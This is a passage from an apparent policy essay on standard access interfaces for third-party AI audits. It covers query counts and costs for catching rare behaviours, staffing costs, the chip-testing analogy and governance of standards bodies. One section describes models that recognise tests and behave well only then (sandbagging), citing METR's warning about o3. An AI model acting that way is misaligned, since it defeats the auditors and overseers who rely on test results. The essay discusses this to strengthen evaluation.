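The field for refused functions gives auditors evidence they can use against a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changes materially, although there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. A strict rule like the one in the example would be simple to apply, but a developer that adjusts its filters every week would never hold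 a valid certificate for long.

Finally, the developer should promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. To check this later, an evaluator can include canary data in the questions, unique strings that a future model could repeat only if its training data contained them.

### How many queries a rare behaviour takes

If a behaviour occurs with frequency p, the probability of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs

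(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a frequency of one in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956, or about 30,000 queries. At 60 a minute, that takes 500 minutes.

The price depends mostly on how long each query is. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that 16,564 short queries to eight mostly small models cost $5.35 in total, or about 0.03 cents each. At the other extreme, *Every Eval Ever* estimates a cost of $0.96, at mid-range prices, for an evaluation in which the tested model and a second model that judges its answers together read 160,000 tokens and write 32,000.

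| Frequency of the behaviour | Queries needed | Time at 60 a minute | Cost of short queries | Cost of long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | $0.10 | $288 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | $1 | $2,880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $10 | $28,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 35 days | $970 | $2.9 million |

The rate of 60 queries a minute is an assumption, and real tests can be slower. The experiment in *The Paradox of Robustness* ran on ordinary computers, used six providers at once and averaged about 30 queries a minute over 9.3 hours. At that pace, 30,000 queries would take almost 17 hours. A standard could set a minimum query rate, as the European Commission can in its access decisions. At 1,000 queries a minute, the same test would take half an hour.

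Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs also takes many more queries than seeing it once. The uncertainty in a count of k rare events is about √k, so measuring the frequency to within 10% takes about 100 events. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries, that means about a million queries. This is still affordable when the answers are short. *Phantom Gains* (2026) collected 3.44 million answers for $3,171, including the cost of training the models.

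The formula assumes the trials are independent and cover the right situations. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behaviour, and the model then shows it in one answer out of ten, the overall frequency is one in 10,000. An evaluator who sends 30,000 different prompts has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. One who sends 30 prompts 1,000 times each has only a 3% chance, because the 30 prompts probably don't include a trigger. A rule that guaranteed evaluators 30,000 queries would therefore achieve little if they had only a few good prompts.

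### Computing costs beyond simple queries

Realistic tests of agents are much more expensive. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one AI model conducted long audits of others, and the main results cost about $160,000. Judging the audits' realism cost roughly as much as running them. Just reading the Hugging Face transcripts took METR about $400,000 worth of model use.

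The price also depends on whose model the evaluator is testing. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that a set of difficult assistant tasks would cost $1,265 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1, at April 2025 prices. If a law gave evaluators a fixed budget in dollars, a developer could shrink the audit by raising its prices. Setting the budget in queries or tokens would avoid this.

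The price per token has fallen, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking was not getting cheaper overall, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Running one software benchmark on some models costs thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a small university group. Free or subsidised queries would probably help such groups more than access to gradients would.

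Goyal and colleagues suggest that evaluators and companies could bargain over these resources, for example by trading access to internals for more queries. A standard could allow this trade for fairness tests, where queries mattered more than the other resources. The trade would be a poor one for detecting substituted answers, because no number of yes-or-no answers helped with that task.

### Engineering, staff and small developers

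Computing may not be the largest expense. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Automation might reduce these costs, but they expect higher stakes could justify spending the savings on more testing.

Published figures for building the interface itself are scarce, so any total rests on assumptions. Suppose ten engineers build it in a year and three more people run it from the first year onwards, each at $500,000 a year including overheads. Suppose also that each year includes two AAL-2 audits at $1 million each and computing for three studies the size of the $160,000 one. The first year would cost about $9 million and each later year about $4 million.

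| Developer's yearly spending on AI | First-year cost as a share of it |
|---|---|
| $3.3 billion (the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold, averaged over three years) | 0.3% |
| $333 million (the Act's lower threshold, averaged over three years) | 2.7% |
| $20 million | 45% |

The largest developers could easily afford the interface even if the estimate is several times too low, but a small developer could not, because most of the work is the same whatever the company's size. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller firms and wants the requirements to match the risk. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from a standard that many firms can afford, but the cost estimate supports the warning.

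Standardisation can also help small developers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that many organisations lack the resources to design their own assessment process. They built a common one and tried it on two quite different systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool. They found specific problems in both, but concluded that the process needed to be flexible.

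A small developer may not have to build much. If it adapts a larger company's model and runs it on the larger company's servers, that company could provide most of the functions, just as a board maker gets test ports by buying chips that have them. A developer that publishes its weights already gives evaluators most of what the core functions provide, and would mainly need to sign its versions and document the rest of its system. Charnock and colleagues also recommend developing shared tools for structured access, which could make that access cheaper and more secure. If a public body paid for an open-source version of the endpoint, small firms could install it without employing ten engineers.

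### Where the comparison with chips fails

A chip tester can check the response to every test pattern against the correct one, which software calculates from the chip's design. No such calculation is possible for most prompts to an AI system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists further difficulties: small changes in the input can change the output, the models are opaque, and their behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. As a result, test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests.

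The guidebook recommends involving testers early and making sure that requirements are testable. This works for narrow rules such as "never report a failed backup as successful", but not for broad ones such as "be honest". Some useful tests don't need a correct answer. The evaluator in the example compared the same model with and without steering, and a check of a model's identity compares two sets of answers. Electronics has a similar gap, since stuck-at tests can't find mistakes in the design.

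The lack of a fault model is a more serious problem. Chip testers can report that their patterns detect 98% of the modelled faults. AI evaluators have no complete list of possible faults, so they can't convert 30,000 queries without a failure into a coverage figure. Auditing games, in which evaluators look for planted flaws, are a partial substitute. If evaluators find 15 of 20, their detection rate for flaws of that kind is about 75%. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and probes that were excellent at detecting familiar lies did badly on new ones.

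Unlike a chip defect, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Such behaviour also makes the query calculation too optimistic. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave once in 100,000 test queries. The chance of catching it with 30,000 queries then falls from 95% to 26%.

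Electronics has some experience with deliberate deception, from research on malicious chips in a test chain. The possibility of strategic behaviour is also an argument for a richer interface that allows steering and fine-tuning, which can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show in an ordinary test. These methods can still miss such behaviour, as the sandbagging game showed, so an evaluator should not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

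The economic difference may be the hardest to overcome. Koblah and colleagues note that designers add test circuitry to cut the cost and time of testing, so the chip maker benefits directly. An AI developer pays for an audit and may get bad publicity from it. Voluntary adoption is therefore likely to stay patchy, which is a reason for a mandate like the one for diagnostic ports in cars.

Governments could change the incentives by refusing to buy unaudited models for uses such as health and defence, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A developer's own safety team could also use the endpoint every day, which would spread the cost and reveal faults before outside auditors used it.

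AI models are easier to test than chips in one respect. A manufacturer has to test every copy of a chip, because each one can have its own defects. All the customers of an AI model use the same weights, so one audit can cover millions of them until the developer changes something.

The comparison is thus strongest for the means of access: a common port, a list of functions, a version code and a system of permissions. It gives little guidance on what counts as passing an audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. A law would confuse the two if it treated the existence of an endpoint as proof of a good audit.

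### Fixed functions or flexible duties

A law could list the functions the interface must provide, or it could require access that is adequate for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Companies also tend to optimise for whatever a rule measures.

The industry has generally preferred flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, described its members' practices for using third-party assessments "where appropriate". Like "adequate" in the EU's Code of Practice, this wording is weak because it leaves the first judgement to the company.

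Fixed lists of AI test functions go out of date quickly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images, and each change created risks that an earlier test would have missed. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. IEEE 1687 took more than eight years from authorisation to approval, which would be far too slow for a list of AI test functions.

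Setting an interface in law early could do lasting damage. If a law had adopted the research API proposed in 2023, companies could later have cited their compliance as a reason to refuse access to activations.

But some parts of an interface change much more slowly than others. Logins, version signatures, error messages and the format of the record would be useful for almost any model, and they help evaluators most if they stay the same. A law could fix these parts and state a general duty to provide access that is adequate for the evaluation, with parity as a safeguard. A separate body could then revise the list of core functions every six or twelve months. Like the boundary-scan committee, it could add new functions as options at first and make them compulsory only after evaluators had shown that they worked.

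### Who should write the standard

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. The authority's enforcement powers remain undefined.

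The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, according to a Chinese news report on the same plan (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work, but some members doubted that the center had enough resources. Others feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

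A standard could favor companies that already meet its requirements. If it required a steering endpoint, a company that already has one would pay nothing extra, while a rival might need a year to build it. A standard could also be too weak, requiring only what the companies that write it already provide. Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They propose a standing audit standards board instead, similar to the independent bodies in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting.

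Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this, based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. A nonprofit body would write standards, inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation if necessary, and government would have final approval of the standards. The body could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To reduce the risk of capture, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

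A government agency could also write the standard. A U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026), has sections on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and on independent verification. An agency would have clearer legal authority than a nonprofit, but it might revise a technical list more slowly.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Desai points out that the White House accord behind the agreement doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

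In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask each company to admit several organisations and let them disclose what access they had. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

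The origin of boundary scan suggests that evaluators should help write the technical standard too. The companies that founded JTAG had boards to test, so the port's users helped design it. An AI standard written only by developers would leave out its main users. Developers still need to take part, because they know what their systems can provide safely, but a public body should have the final decision.

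The division of votes among groups would also matter. IEEE required 75% approval for its 2013 revision of boundary scan. Under that rule, a committee of twelve developers and three evaluators could pass a standard that every evaluator opposed. If five groups each held a fifth of the votes, for example developers, evaluators, governments, business customers and academic researchers, no group could pass or block a standard alone.
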